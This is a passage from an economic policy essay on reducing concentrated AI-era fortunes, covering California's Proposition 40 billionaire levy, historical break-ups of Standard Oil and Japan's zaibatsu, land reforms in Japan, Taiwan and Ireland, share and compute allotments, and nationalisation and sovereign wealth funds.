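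The levy also divided Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for it, while Governor Gavin Newsom said it would drive rich taxpayers away. The California Teachers Association and the California Medical Association also opposed it. In June the union behind the levy offered to reduce the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office said the tax would still be fundamentally flawed.

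In an October poll by the University of California, Berkeley, 45 percent of registered voters were in favour and 43 percent were against. In the election on 3 November, about 52 percent voted no, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The Associated Press called the result six days later, with 5.79 million votes against and 5.16 million in favour. Voters narrowly approved Proposition 42.

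How much the spending mattered is unclear. In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington state kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million. Campaigns over the tax measures in Washington and Colorado cost far less. Voters may have worried more about billionaires leaving than about taxing high incomes. Still, Proposition 40 came much closer to passing than the Swiss inheritance tax, which 78 percent of voters had rejected a year earlier.

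The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). State legislators can no longer pass such a tax, because Proposition 42 added a ban to the state constitution. Another ballot measure could remove the ban by amending the constitution, as Proposition 40 would have done. But billionaires now have two years' notice, which gives them a reason to leave before the vote. If they leave and the measure fails, California would lose their income tax and collect nothing from the levy.

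### How fast AI fortunes would recover

After a levy at rate L, a fortune has (1 − L) of its earlier share of wealth. The share then grows by a factor of (1 + r) / (1 + g) each year, where r is the fortune's return and g is the growth of total wealth. The number of years it takes to recover is:

n = ln(1 / (1 − L)) / ln((1 + r) / (1 + g))

The table applies this to a fortune whose owner spends nothing and pays the whole levy at once, in a country where total wealth grows by 4 percent a year.

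| Levy | Recovery at a 7% return | Recovery at a 40% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, as in Proposition 40 | 1.8 years | 2 months |
| 50% | 24 years | 2.3 years |
| 85%, as for Japan's ten richest family groups | 67 years | 6.4 years |

Proposition 40 would have raised money without noticeably reducing the billionaires' share of wealth for long. Its text said the tax would "only modestly slow" the growth of their fortunes. A levy meant to shrink AI fortunes would need a rate closer to Japan's. Such a levy would have had to take about 58 percent of Musk's fortune just to cancel the rise in his share of total wealth in the year to March 2026, assuming total wealth grew by 4 percent.

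### Choosing the day

The valuation date matters even more for a one-off levy than for an annual tax, where a high valuation in one year can balance a low one in another. A levy values assets only once, and AI companies' share prices are volatile, so an unlucky date can cost either the owner or the government billions of dollars.

Instalments help owners find the cash but do not solve this problem, because the total bill is fixed in dollars. If the shares keep rising by 40 percent a year after the valuation date, paying through Proposition 40's instalments would be equivalent to paying about 3.3 percent at the start, even with the 7.5 percent charge. Using the average share price over a year would reduce the effect of any one day's price but would not protect owners from a later crash.

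Payment in shares, which Zucman suggested for his annual tax, would work better because it needs no valuation date. The government could sell the shares gradually or keep them, as it could under a proposed 50 percent levy on AI companies' own stock. California's deferral accounts would have had a similar effect for unlisted companies, since the state's claim would have risen and fallen with the value of the stake. But the state might have waited decades for its money if founders kept their shares.

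A low levy does little to reduce a founder's control of a company. In October 2026, Meta disclosed an agreement under which Mark Zuckerberg would stay in California for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances. In return, he would receive non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax while keeping his votes. In Japan, by contrast, the finance ministry took about half of the 1.2 billion yen in securities that 56 members of the *zaibatsu* families held personally, and the occupation authorities also forced family members out of their positions in the companies.

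## Breaking up companies and business groups

A tax takes part of what a company's owners hold and leaves the company as it is. Governments can also change the company itself by splitting it up, cutting its ties to other companies or opening its technology to rivals. Marquis (2026) supports wealth taxes but argues in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease* that fortunes will keep concentrating unless governments also confront corporate power.

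Antitrust law is meant to reduce market power, a company's ability to charge more than it could if it had strong rivals, rather than its owners' wealth. Suppose a founder owns 4 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake of $40 billion. If a court splits the company into four equal ones and shareholders receive shares in each, the founder owns 4 percent of each $250 billion company, and the combined stake is still worth $40 billion. The founder loses money only if the four companies compete and earn less. If competition reduced their combined value to $750 billion, the stake would fall to $30 billion. Most of the lost profit would go to customers through lower prices, and none of it directly to the government.

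### Why Rockefeller got richer

In the late nineteenth century, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had as much as 90 percent of American kerosene refining capacity. In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to break up into 34 parts. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million at the time and more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. His fortune grew by about 50 percent a year over that period.

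The court took nothing from Standard Oil's shareholders, who received shares in the new companies. The people who had controlled Standard Oil therefore owned all of its successors. Many of these were regional companies, and because they had the same owners, they had little reason to undercut one another.

This explains why Rockefeller's fortune did not shrink, but not why it tripled. Demand for gasoline was growing quickly, and the price rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913. Investors may also have undervalued Standard Oil, which had stayed off the New York Stock Exchange and issued no annual reports to shareholders. The end of a long legal fight could have raised share prices too. The Cato Institute cites a 2004 study that found no support for the explanations it tested, including these three.

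The break-up may also have made Rockefeller richer by allowing wider use of a better technology. A chemist at the Indiana subsidiary had developed thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline obtained from a barrel of oil. Standard Oil's headquarters considered large-scale use foolhardy, and the subsidiary went ahead only after becoming independent. The limited financial data do not confirm this explanation either.

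The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the tripling as evidence that the remedy failed, but a rising fortune doesn't show whether the break-up helped or hurt customers. New competitors had already cut Standard Oil's share of refining to less than 70 percent by 1911, so the court's effect on competition is hard to measure.

### How a family controls companies it barely owns

Other measures target control of companies. A business group is a set of companies that one family or firm controls through chains of shareholdings. Economists call a group with several levels of shareholdings a pyramid.

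Suppose company D is worth $1 billion. Company C's only asset is 51 percent of D, so C is worth $510 million. B's only asset is 51 percent of C, A's only asset is 51 percent of B, and a family owns 51 percent of A. The family's stake is worth $68 million, or 6.8 percent of D. But because each owner in the chain holds a majority of the next company, the family can choose D's directors. Adding two more companies to the chain would reduce the family's stake to 1.8 percent without weakening its control.

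The Van Sweringen brothers, American railway financiers, used such a chain in the 1920s. With less than $20 million, they controlled eight railways that had over $2 billion in assets, according to a 1932 book quoted in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010).

Dismantling a pyramid does not necessarily make its owner poorer. If the family in the example had to own its companies directly, it would still have $68 million, but that would buy a majority of a company worth $133 million instead of one worth $1 billion.

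### The American measures of 1935

Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), in *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*, report that business groups held 55 percent of the assets of American non-financial companies in 1932. By 1950 the groups' share had fallen to 9 percent, and family-controlled groups had almost disappeared.

President Franklin Roosevelt thought ordinary antitrust law was inadequate against companies that spanned many industries. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which banned pyramids of more than two levels in electricity and gas. It also made groups sell companies outside a single industry or in states that did not border one another. The industry challenged the law in 58 lawsuits, and by 1944 the groups had sold only 22 percent of the assets concerned. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to reorganise the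 groups, and the reorganisation was nearly complete by the early 1950s.

Congress also began taxing dividends that one company paid to another, which had been tax-free since 1918. From 1936 the effective rate was about 2.25 percent each time a dividend moved up a level, so five levels took about 11 percent of the dividend. Morck (2005) shows the effect of a higher rate in *How to Eliminate Pyramidal Business Groups*. At the American rates of the early 2000s, including 7 percent at each level, tax took 62 percent of a company's profit if it passed through five other companies before reaching the owner, and 45 percent if it went to the owner directly.

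A group could avoid the tax by owning more than 85 percent of a subsidiary, but then it had to put up most of the money itself. Congress also made it cheaper to comply by letting groups liquidate subsidiaries without paying capital gains tax.

Morck believes the dividend tax quickly destroyed the pyramids, but Bank and Cheffins disagree. They looked at 424 cases in which one company owned at least 10 percent of another at the end of 1935, and found that most owners kept their stakes over the next few years. In their view, the tax was too small to matter, and pyramids had never been common outside utilities.

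The figures that Hamdani and colleagues cite, from a later study co-written by Morck, Kosenko and Yafeh, don't fully fit either account. Most groups in that study were not in utilities, so pyramids were more widespread than Bank and Cheffins thought. But groups still held 45 percent of non-financial assets in 1940, five years after the tax began. The groups collapsed in the 1940s, when Congress had raised the tax substantially and regulators were actively enforcing the utility law, so Bank and Cheffins are probably right that a low rate did little by itself.

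In Britain, by contrast, a 1968 stock exchange rule required anyone who acquired 30 percent of a listed company to take over all of it. Owners of business groups then had to pay for full control of their companies or risk losing them to hostile bidders. According to research cited by Morck, this rule ended British business groups in the 1970s.

### Japan's zaibatsu

Before the Second World War, Japan's family-controlled *zaibatsu* groups held more than a quarter of the country's capital assets. The American occupation authorities blamed them for helping the militarists and set up a commission to dismantle them. The commission and other agencies took over shares equal to more than 40 percent of all corporate assets. They offered these first to employees and then to people living near the factories. A law of January 1948 barred the families' close relatives from senior posts in the companies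 for ten years and forced out nearly 2,800 executives the families had appointed.

The families received payment for these shares. The original plan was to pay them in government bonds that they could not sell or borrow against for ten years, but Ericson found that the Japanese commission persuaded the Americans to allow cash instead. He estimates that the Mitsui families received almost 1.2 billion yen for holding-company shares with a paid-up value (the amount shareholders had originally put in) of 630 million. The Yasuda family received 90 million yen for shares with a paid-up value of 145 million. Inflation and the capital levy then destroyed most of the families' wealth.

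A few owners regained some of what they had lost. Employees of a hotel and golf resort sold their shares to its former owner, Ōkura Kishichirō, to prevent a scrap-iron dealer from getting it. Descendants of several families later became senior managers, but none of the families regained control of a large group.

The companies themselves regrouped. Individuals owned about 70 percent of listed shares by 1950, an all-time high, but within a few years that proportion had fallen back to its pre-war level. Banks and companies bought the shares and formed new groups, called *keiretsu*, whose members owned stakes in one another. The occupation authorities had left the big banks almost untouched, partly because they feared that Japan would turn communist. Power passed from families to banks and managers, and ordinary shareholders gained little of it.

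Miwa and Ramseyer (2005) argue in *The Good Occupation* that the occupation's early economic programme was mostly retribution. They write that officials used the *zaibatsu* as a pretext for trying to liquidate more than 500 of Japan's largest companies, including many that the *zaibatsu* families did not own, until Washington stopped them. They argue that the economy recovered despite the occupation, after voters in 1949 elected politicians who abolished wartime economic controls.

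Much of this criticism concerns those controls, so it does not show that removing the families did harm, but it does weaken the claim that the dissolution caused Japan's boom. Because Washington intervened, no one knows what breaking up 500 large companies would have done.

### Korea and Israel

Korea tried a milder approach after its 1997 financial crisis. It made the family-controlled *chaebol* groups publish better accounts, appoint independent directors and treat small shareholders more fairly, but did not aim to break them up. Between 2001 and 2017 the economy grew by about 170 percent before adjusting for inflation, while Samsung's assets grew by 570 percent.

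Israel passed a stricter law in 2013. It limited pyramids to two levels by the end of 2019 and forbade large groups from owning both financial and non-financial businesses. It also required antitrust officials to consider concentration across the whole economy instead of one industry at a time. The number of groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 by 2019. Their share of the value of the Tel Aviv stock market, excluding companies also listed abroad, fell from more than 70 percent in 2010 to about 30 percent.

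Hamdani and colleagues warn against crediting all of this to the law. Some of the decline came earlier, and most groups that sold companies did so because they had borrowed too much. Of the 28 companies that the limit on levels affected, 21 left the stock exchange or merged with another company in the group. The owners bought out the other shareholders and kept control of the same businesses.

Hamdani and colleagues conclude from the four countries that governments need to apply several measures designed specifically for business groups, keep applying them for many years, and stop banks from taking the families' place. General antitrust enforcement and better shareholder protection were not enough. Hamdani and colleagues call these conclusions tentative because four countries are a small sample that they did not choose at random. The two most complete successes came in the United States during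 a depression and in Japan during a military occupation.

### Opening up a company's inventions

A government can also leave a company whole and make it share its technology. In 1956 AT&T's Bell System, which dominated American telephony, settled antitrust charges that it had shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement required it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

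Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with similar patents owned by other companies. After the settlement made Bell's patents free to license, inventions that built on them increased by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. In the 2020 version, Watzinger and colleagues describe the increase as lasting but find it only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still made its own telecommunications equipment, so outside inventors could use the patents but had trouble finding a buyer.

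### What each measure would do to AI companies

Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models. A company like this could give its own model developers scarce chips first, or charge rivals more for them. Separating the three businesses would remove the incentive to do so. Google's founders would own the same percentages of all three companies, so their wealth would fall only if the separate businesses earned less in total.

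Competition threatens Jensen Huang's fortune more than a break-up would, because Nvidia earns most of its money from one kind of product. If rival chips forced Nvidia to cut its prices, his shares would lose value whether or not anyone split the company.

Regulators could also make companies sell their stakes in one another. If Amazon gave its Anthropic shares to its own shareholders, Jeff Bezos would own some of them directly and be no poorer. Amazon would have less reason to favour Anthropic over other customers, but the two companies would still depend on each other through their long-term contract for chips and cloud services. Banning such investments could reduce competition, since new developers often need a large company's money to pay for compute.

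Limiting extra votes would reduce founders' power most directly. The 1935 rules would not apply to Anthropic and Meta, because their founders control them through special shares rather than a chain of companies. With one vote per share, the votes of Anthropic's seven founders would fall from 50.1 percent to about 9 percent, and Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta. Nobody would have to give up any shares. Founders might reply that their votes let them put safety or long-term research ahead of quarterly profits. This reply has some merit, since outside shareholders could well care less about safety than a founder does, but it depends on trusting a few people whom shareholders cannot remove.

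A rule modelled on the AT&T settlement would require AI companies to license their existing models free of charge. The owners' losses would be limited, because new models soon make old ones less valuable. But sharing models would be riskier than sharing patents, because anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take the weights back. Regulators could instead require companies to sell access to models or compute on equal terms. Judging by the AT&T case, small firms would benefit mainly in fields that the AI companies do not already dominate, such as specialised medical or engineering software.

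### Cases in late 2026

No court has broken up a large AI company, and American judges seem more willing to open up a dominant company to rivals than to split it. Two US federal judges found that Google had illegally monopolised online search and advertising technology, but neither ordered a break-up (Hendrix, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, 2026). In 2025 the judge in the search case let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with rivals, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The decision on advertising came in September 2026 (Deutscher, *In landmark ruling, court declines to break up Google’s advertising business*, 2026).

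*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are investigating whether companies could monopolise key parts of the AI supply chain. In December 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into companies' conduct rather than their ownership: one into whether Meta's rules kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and another into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

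In a different kind of antitrust case, users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs call the agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint, Morales (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

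### Scale, security and racing

Breaking up AI companies could waste money. If training a leading model costs $10 billion, four companies that each train one spend $40 billion, and each spreads its cost over fewer customers. This is a strong argument against splitting up a model developer, but a weaker one against separating models from data centres, because Anthropic already trains leading models largely on compute that it buys from others. One argument for breakups is that large companies can overlook good ideas, as Standard Oil's headquarters did with thermal cracking.

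Opponents can also argue that a few large companies are easier to protect from spies and hackers, and that a break-up would help China catch up. More developers would mean more places from which someone could steal a model. But when a country relies on two or three developers, a single theft or failure does more damage. A government could require the same security from every developer, though small ones would find it harder to afford.

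The most serious objection to breaking up AI companies is that more competitors would race harder and test less. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust official holds nearly the opposite view, that competition reduces the risks of AI. Customers who can switch may leave a company whose models are unsafe, but this does not protect people who never chose the product. How much a break-up would intensify the race depends on how the government divides the company. Splitting OpenAI in two would add a developer, whereas separating Google's cloud business from its models would not.

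The leading AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they can slow AI development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect them from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A joint slowdown could allow more time for safety tests, but it could also keep the leaders' profits and share prices high by holding back rivals. If the law instead set a minimum testing period for every developer, the companies would not need a private agreement, and a new competitor could not gain an advantage by skipping the tests.

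## Land reform and spreading ownership to individuals

Land reform transfers property to new owners, unlike a company break-up, which usually leaves the same shareholders owning the pieces. Typically, the state caps how much land a household may own, buys the excess at a fixed price and resells it to the people who already farm it.

The price the state pays for land determines how much a landlord loses. Suppose an estate is worth $10 million and the ceiling lets its owner keep $1 million of land. If the state pays $9 million for the rest, the landlord is as rich as before but no longer has tenants. If it pays $3 million, a third of the market value, the landlord ends up with $4 million in total. If it pays $9 million in bonds and consumer prices then rise tenfold, the bonds buy only what $900,000 bought before. These three cases roughly match Ireland, Taiwan and Japan, in that order.

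### How Japan, Taiwan and Ireland paid landlords

Under the American occupation, Japan's government bought farmland from landlords between 1947 and 1950. Landlords who lived near their land could keep about one hectare of what they rented out, while absentee landlords had to sell all of it. Elected local commissions, on which tenants held more seats than landlords, chose which plots to buy.

The Japanese state paid landlords 40 times the yearly rent for paddy fields, but it used the rents of 1945. Consumer prices rose by more than 610 percent in 1946 and more than 100 percent in 1947 (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025, *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*), so the payment had lost over nine-tenths of its purchasing power before most of the land changed hands. *Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura 2022) gives an average price of about 9,800 yen per hectare of paddy, including a supplement. A landlord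 who sold three hectares received about 29,000 yen, less than a third of what an industrial worker earned in 1950. Tenants could pay over thirty years, but most finished within a year or two.

Taiwan's Nationalist government, which had just lost mainland China to the Communists, capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest in 1949. In 1951 it began selling public land, much of it confiscated from Japanese sugar companies. A 1953 law broke up private holdings above about three hectares of average paddy land. Chiang and colleagues estimate that tenants paid roughly 32 percent of the land's market value. Landlords received 70 percent of the official price in bonds and 30 percent in shares of state-owned companies, according to Taiwan Today. The government repaid the bonds in rice or sweet potatoes, so inflation could not wipe out their value as it had in Japan.

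In Ireland, the British government encouraged landlords to sell to their tenants instead of forcing them to. Jones, in *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*, puts the average price under the 1903 law at 22 years' rent, plus a 12 percent bonus for landlords who sold their whole tenanted estates. The government paid the landlord in cash, and the tenant repaid the price over 68.5 years. Guinnane and Miller (1995), in *The Limits to Land Reform*, give the yearly payment as 3.25 percent of the price. At these rates, a tenant who had paid £20 a year in rent bought the farm for £440 and then paid £14.30 a year. The landlord received £493 with the bonus, and British taxpayers covered the subsidy.

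The table compares the three programmes. The Irish ownership figures come from the Irish Farmers Journal and cover almost fifty years, including earlier purchase laws.

| | Japan, 1947–50 | Taiwan, 1953 | Ireland, 1903 and 1909 laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land transferred | 2 million hectares | 139,000 hectares | 4.4 million hectares |
| Price | 40 times the 1945 rent (paddy) | About 32% of market value | About 22 years' rent plus 12% at first, later 19 years' rent |
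| Form of payment | Cash or 30-year bonds | Crop bonds and company shares | Cash, then mostly government stock |
| Owned by the people farming it | 54% before, 90% after | 59% before, 90% after | 3% before, 63% after |

### What happened to landlords' power

Landlords in Ireland had disappeared as a class by the Second World War. In Japan, a 1952 law preserved the new distribution of farmland by strictly regulating further sales, although many Western observers had expected landlords to return once the occupation troops left.

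Taiwan's landlords received company shares as compensation for their land, but Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, report that local elites soon acquired the shares. Families that had been prominent before the war dominated the companies' boards after 1954, so the compensated landlords generally did not exchange power over tenants for power over these companies. Taiwan Today, a government magazine, reported, however, that most landlords had become merchants and industrialists, including one who sold 30 hectares and made more money from textiles. Researchers disagree about whether the government had priced the shares too high or too low, but either way, ordinary holders had trouble selling at a good price because Taiwan had no public stock market.

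The new owners became a conservative force. Chiang and colleagues compared Japanese villages and towns and found that where an additional 10 percent of households had received land, right-wing parties won about 0.6 percentage points more of the vote in 1955. They attribute this to the new owners wanting stability because they now had property to lose. Gratitude is a less likely explanation, because the Socialists had also supported the reform and led the government during part of it.

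### Whether farms produced more

A tenant who hands over half the harvest keeps only half of what extra work produces, so owning the land should raise output. But a ceiling on farm size can stop good farmers from expanding.

The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer found that the Japanese districts where the most land changed hands had the slowest growth in farm productivity afterwards. He argues that renting had been a form of credit because it let farmers use land without buying it, and that the reform largely closed off this source of capital. Kitamura did find benefits after cheap farm machines became available in the late 1950s. Places with more owner-farmers bought far more machines and earned more from farming, and more of their young people moved to the cities. The effect was larger where more farmers belonged to cooperatives, their main lenders, probably because owners could use land as collateral.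 The higher incomes are stronger evidence of greater efficiency than the extra machines are, since small farms may each buy a machine that a large farm would use more fully.

South Korea redistributed land in 1950 with a similar ceiling. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, found that rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more in counties where tenants had farmed 10 percentage points more of the land. But their comparison runs from 1933 to 1960, so two wars could also have influenced the result.

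Taiwan's government transferred both private estates and public land held by sugar companies to farmers. Kim and Wang found that selling the public land raised rice yields, probably because farmers could now plant a second rice crop. Breaking up the private estates did not raise yields, perhaps because many of the new farms were too small. Yields grew by more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961, and the public land sales explain at most a sixth of that growth.

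In Ireland, output per acre grew by less than 7 percent between the 1870s and the 1910s. Earlier laws had already protected tenants from eviction and high rents, so buying their farms gave them little new reason to invest. The effect of land reform on output seems to depend on what held farmers back beforehand. The reforms redistributed wealth in all these countries, whether or not they raised output.

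### When governments take land from the rich

Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, expects land redistribution when rulers have split from the landowning elite and few institutions can block a reform. Rural pressure makes it more likely. Autocrats meet these conditions more often than elected governments, because parliaments and courts give landowners several chances to stop a law. In an interview with Saleh (2025), Albertus said that the land transfers of the past two centuries also changed "who holds power".

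Japan and Taiwan fit this account well. Foreign generals ruled Japan, and Taiwan's governing party had come from the mainland and had few ties to local landowners. Taiwan's landlords still limited the 1953 law by lobbying against it. In the Philippines, landowners had close ties to politicians and weakened both the laws and their enforcement. Britain, a parliamentary state, overcame landlords' opposition by paying them well.

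### Russia's vouchers

Giving away shares in companies has a much worse record. From 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. High inflation was destroying their savings, and few could judge what a factory was worth, so many sold their vouchers for cash, often for less than $20. At $20 each, vouchers for about 148 million people would have cost about $3 billion, although they could be exchanged for shares in a large part of Russian industry.

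Many of the funds collapsed. In most companies, employees and managers together obtained a majority of the shares on favourable terms. Managers then bought out workers or pressed them to vote with management. The reformers had made vouchers tradable so that shares would move to people who could run companies better. The vouchers contributed to Russia's new fortunes, but some of the largest came from auctions in 1995, in which well-connected banks obtained stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply.

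South Korea's land reform prohibited new owners from selling, giving away or mortgaging their land until they had paid for it, and Taiwan's banned resale for ten years unless the owner paid early. New owners also had less reason to sell, because they knew what their fields produced and lived on that produce.

Such restrictions help poor owners keep their property, but they can also stop them from borrowing against it. Irish tenants had been able to borrow against their right to stay on a farm, but the 1903 law capped further mortgages at ten times the yearly payment to the state. In an example from Guinnane and Miller, a tenant with rights worth £111 could borrow no more than £47 after buying the farm.

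### Dividing an AI company

In 1953 the average Taiwanese family that benefited from the land-to-the-tiller law received 0.7 hectares, which it could farm by itself. A small piece of a frontier AI company could not operate by itself, because the company needs its staff, models and compute to work together, so a government can divide only the shares. The stakes of Anthropic's seven founders, worth about $161 billion on the first day of trading, would come to about $470 for each of some 340 million Americans. The $2.8 trillion that the ten richest people own would come to about $8,200 per American, if selling or transferring the shares did not lower their price. That would increase the wealth of the bottom half of households by about a third.

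In the United States, a ceiling on shareholdings would probably follow the Irish model, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property, and courts normally base it on market value. The founders would stay as rich as before, but their fortunes would stop growing with the company. If they received government bonds that paid 4 percent, for example, their wealth would grow far more slowly than AI shares did in the boom. They could get around this by selling the bonds and buying shares in other AI companies, unless the law prevented it.

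Transferring shares without compensation would shrink the fortunes immediately, and the effect would last longer than that of a levy whose proceeds the government spends. If citizens receive half of a founder's shares and keep them, their half grows as fast as the founder's, so the founder cannot end up with more than they have without buying shares back. Resale rules therefore matter more than they would for a slow-growing asset.

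### Individual share accounts

The United States already has a small programme of this kind. Under a law passed in 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track US share indexes, which include many AI companies, and the child normally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by age 18. But families can add up to $5,000 a year, and those that add the full amount every year would have another $170,000. The accounts could therefore widen the wealth gap between children even if no one sold a share.

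Accounts meant to spread ownership would need equal deposits, new deposits for each generation, a low limit on private contributions, and a ban on borrowing against the shares. A ban on selling that ends at 18 only delays the problem Russia had, since the young adults who most need cash will sell first. But a permanent ban would give holders no income from their shares if AI companies reinvested all their profits. One compromise would let holders sell a small fixed percentage each year.

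### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give everyone an individual stake in productive assets. In one version that Growiec and colleagues survey, large companies would have to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad.

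Growiec and colleagues prefer giving people stakes in companies to a basic income funded by taxes on capital, because stakes change who owns the capital. Under a tax, the owners keep their capital and have an incentive to hide profits or lobby for smaller payments. A stake also grows automatically when the companies do. But Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their stakes, or the effect on inequality would collapse.

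In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed a way to combine trading with such limits. Every adult would receive coupons that could buy shares but not be exchanged for money, and the holdings would return to the state at death. People could swap shares in a failing company for shares in another, but a rich investor could not buy up their stakes. New share issues are another risk. If an AI company sold many new shares to pay for compute, citizens' stakes would shrink unless their fund received some of them.

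In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue for spreading ownership before AI makes its owners powerful enough to resist. Huang works at Anthropic and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The political argument is strong, but the financial advantage of acting early has already shrunk. Anthropic's share price already reflects very high expected profits, so a government that bought shares at the market price would pay for those profits in advance. Citizens would gain only if they received the shares for less than the market price or if the company did better than investors expected.

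### Allotments of compute

Huang and Manning also suggest treating compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. Compute is more like land than company shares are, because people can divide it and use their part. Suppose a government reserved one million chips for 340 million people. If the chips ran all year, each person would get about 26 hours on one chip, worth $77 at a rental price of $3 an hour. That is enough to run an AI model for small jobs but far too little to train a leading one, which takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks.

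Most people would probably rent out their hours, often to the same AI companies. This would give them some income without concentrating ownership, as long as they could not sell future years' allotments. The allotment would also have to be a share of current capacity, since particular chips become outdated within a few years. Citizens would still need a model to run. If only a few companies had good ones, those companies could raise their prices and capture much of the allotment's value.

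### Who would vote the shares

An allotment of compute carries no votes in an AI company, and a small shareholding carries very few. If 340 million people together owned half of a company with one vote per share, they would have half the votes, but each would have too little influence to make reading the accounts worthwhile. A founder with 10 percent could often outvote them because so few of them would vote. At Anthropic, even if citizens owned every ordinary share, they could not outvote the founders' special share unless the voting rules changed.

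Citizens could let a fund manager vote their shares, as most people with index funds do, but this would give the manager control. They could instead elect trustees to vote all their shares together, which would make the arrangement similar to a fund held collectively by the state. If the shares were worth enough to matter to households, citizens might behave like Japan's new landowners and oppose policies that threatened the value of their property, including stricter rules for AI companies.

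## Public ownership and sovereign wealth funds

A state can own shares on behalf of all its citizens instead of dividing the shares among them. It can take over whole companies, which is called nationalisation, or hold part of many companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public.

As in land reform, whether the former owners become poorer depends on the price. If the government pays full market value, they lose control of the company but keep their wealth, and the public gains only if the company later earns more than the government's borrowing costs.

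### Britain's nationalisations

Between 1945 and 1951, Britain's Labour government took over the Bank of England, the coal mines, the railways, electricity, gas and most of the steel industry. It paid the owners in government bonds. Someone who had been receiving £12 a year from £100 of Bank of England stock got £400 of bonds at 3 percent, which paid the same £12 a year. The government paid roughly the stock market price for railway shares.

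These owners lost control of the companies but very little money at first. Those who kept the bonds lost more to inflation. British consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1948 and 1975, so by the end of that period the interest bought less than a quarter as much. Owners who sold the bonds early and bought shares escaped most of this loss.

The industries performed unevenly under state ownership. Output per worker grew quickly in electricity and gas, but the railways made losses from the mid-1950s as traffic moved to the roads, and coal lost customers to oil. Private railways in the United States declined in the same decades, so public ownership was probably not the main cause of the British railways' decline. Conservative governments sold most of the steel companies in the 1950s and nearly all the other industries in the 1980s and 1990s.

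### The oil nationalisations of the 1970s

Oil-exporting countries paid much less. When Kuwait took full control of its oil in 1975, BP and Gulf Oil asked for $2 billion for their remaining share and received $50 million. Venezuela paid about $1 billion in 1976 for its whole oil industry, based on the book value of wells and equipment. Neither government paid for the profits the companies had expected to earn. They argued that the oil in the ground had always belonged to the state.

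Saudi Arabia bought the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and paid its former American owners to keep helping run it. Aramco is still one of the most profitable companies in the world. Venezuela's state oil company also did well at first, and the country produced more than 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s. After a strike in 2002–03, the government dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees, and it later spent elsewhere much of the money the oil fields needed. By 2020 output was well below 1 million barrels a day, although American sanctions also contributed to the fall.

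Losing staff would hurt an AI company even more than an oil company, because the oil stays in the ground when engineers leave. If a government paid only book value, AI owners would also lose more than the oil companies did, because an AI company's book value can be a tiny fraction of its market value.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway collects money from oil by taxing oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owning direct stakes in many fields, and holding two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The high tax does little to discourage investment because companies can deduct their costs. For example, a field might cost $10 billion and bring in $15 billion. With a simple 78 percent tax on the difference and full refunds for costs, the company in effect puts in $2.2 billion and gets back $3.3 billion. Its return is 50 percent, the same as without the tax.

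Norway puts its state oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, which keeps the money from overheating the country's economy. Governments normally spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, which is its expected return after inflation. According to the British magazine Prospect, the fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and owns more than 2 percent of all European shares.

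Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion, about $120,000 per resident. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. It peaked at $3,284 in 2022, fell to $1,312 the next year and is $1,200 for 2026, about 1 percent of each resident's share of the fund. The state spends much of the remaining income on its budget, so the dividend depends on political decisions as well as the fund's returns.

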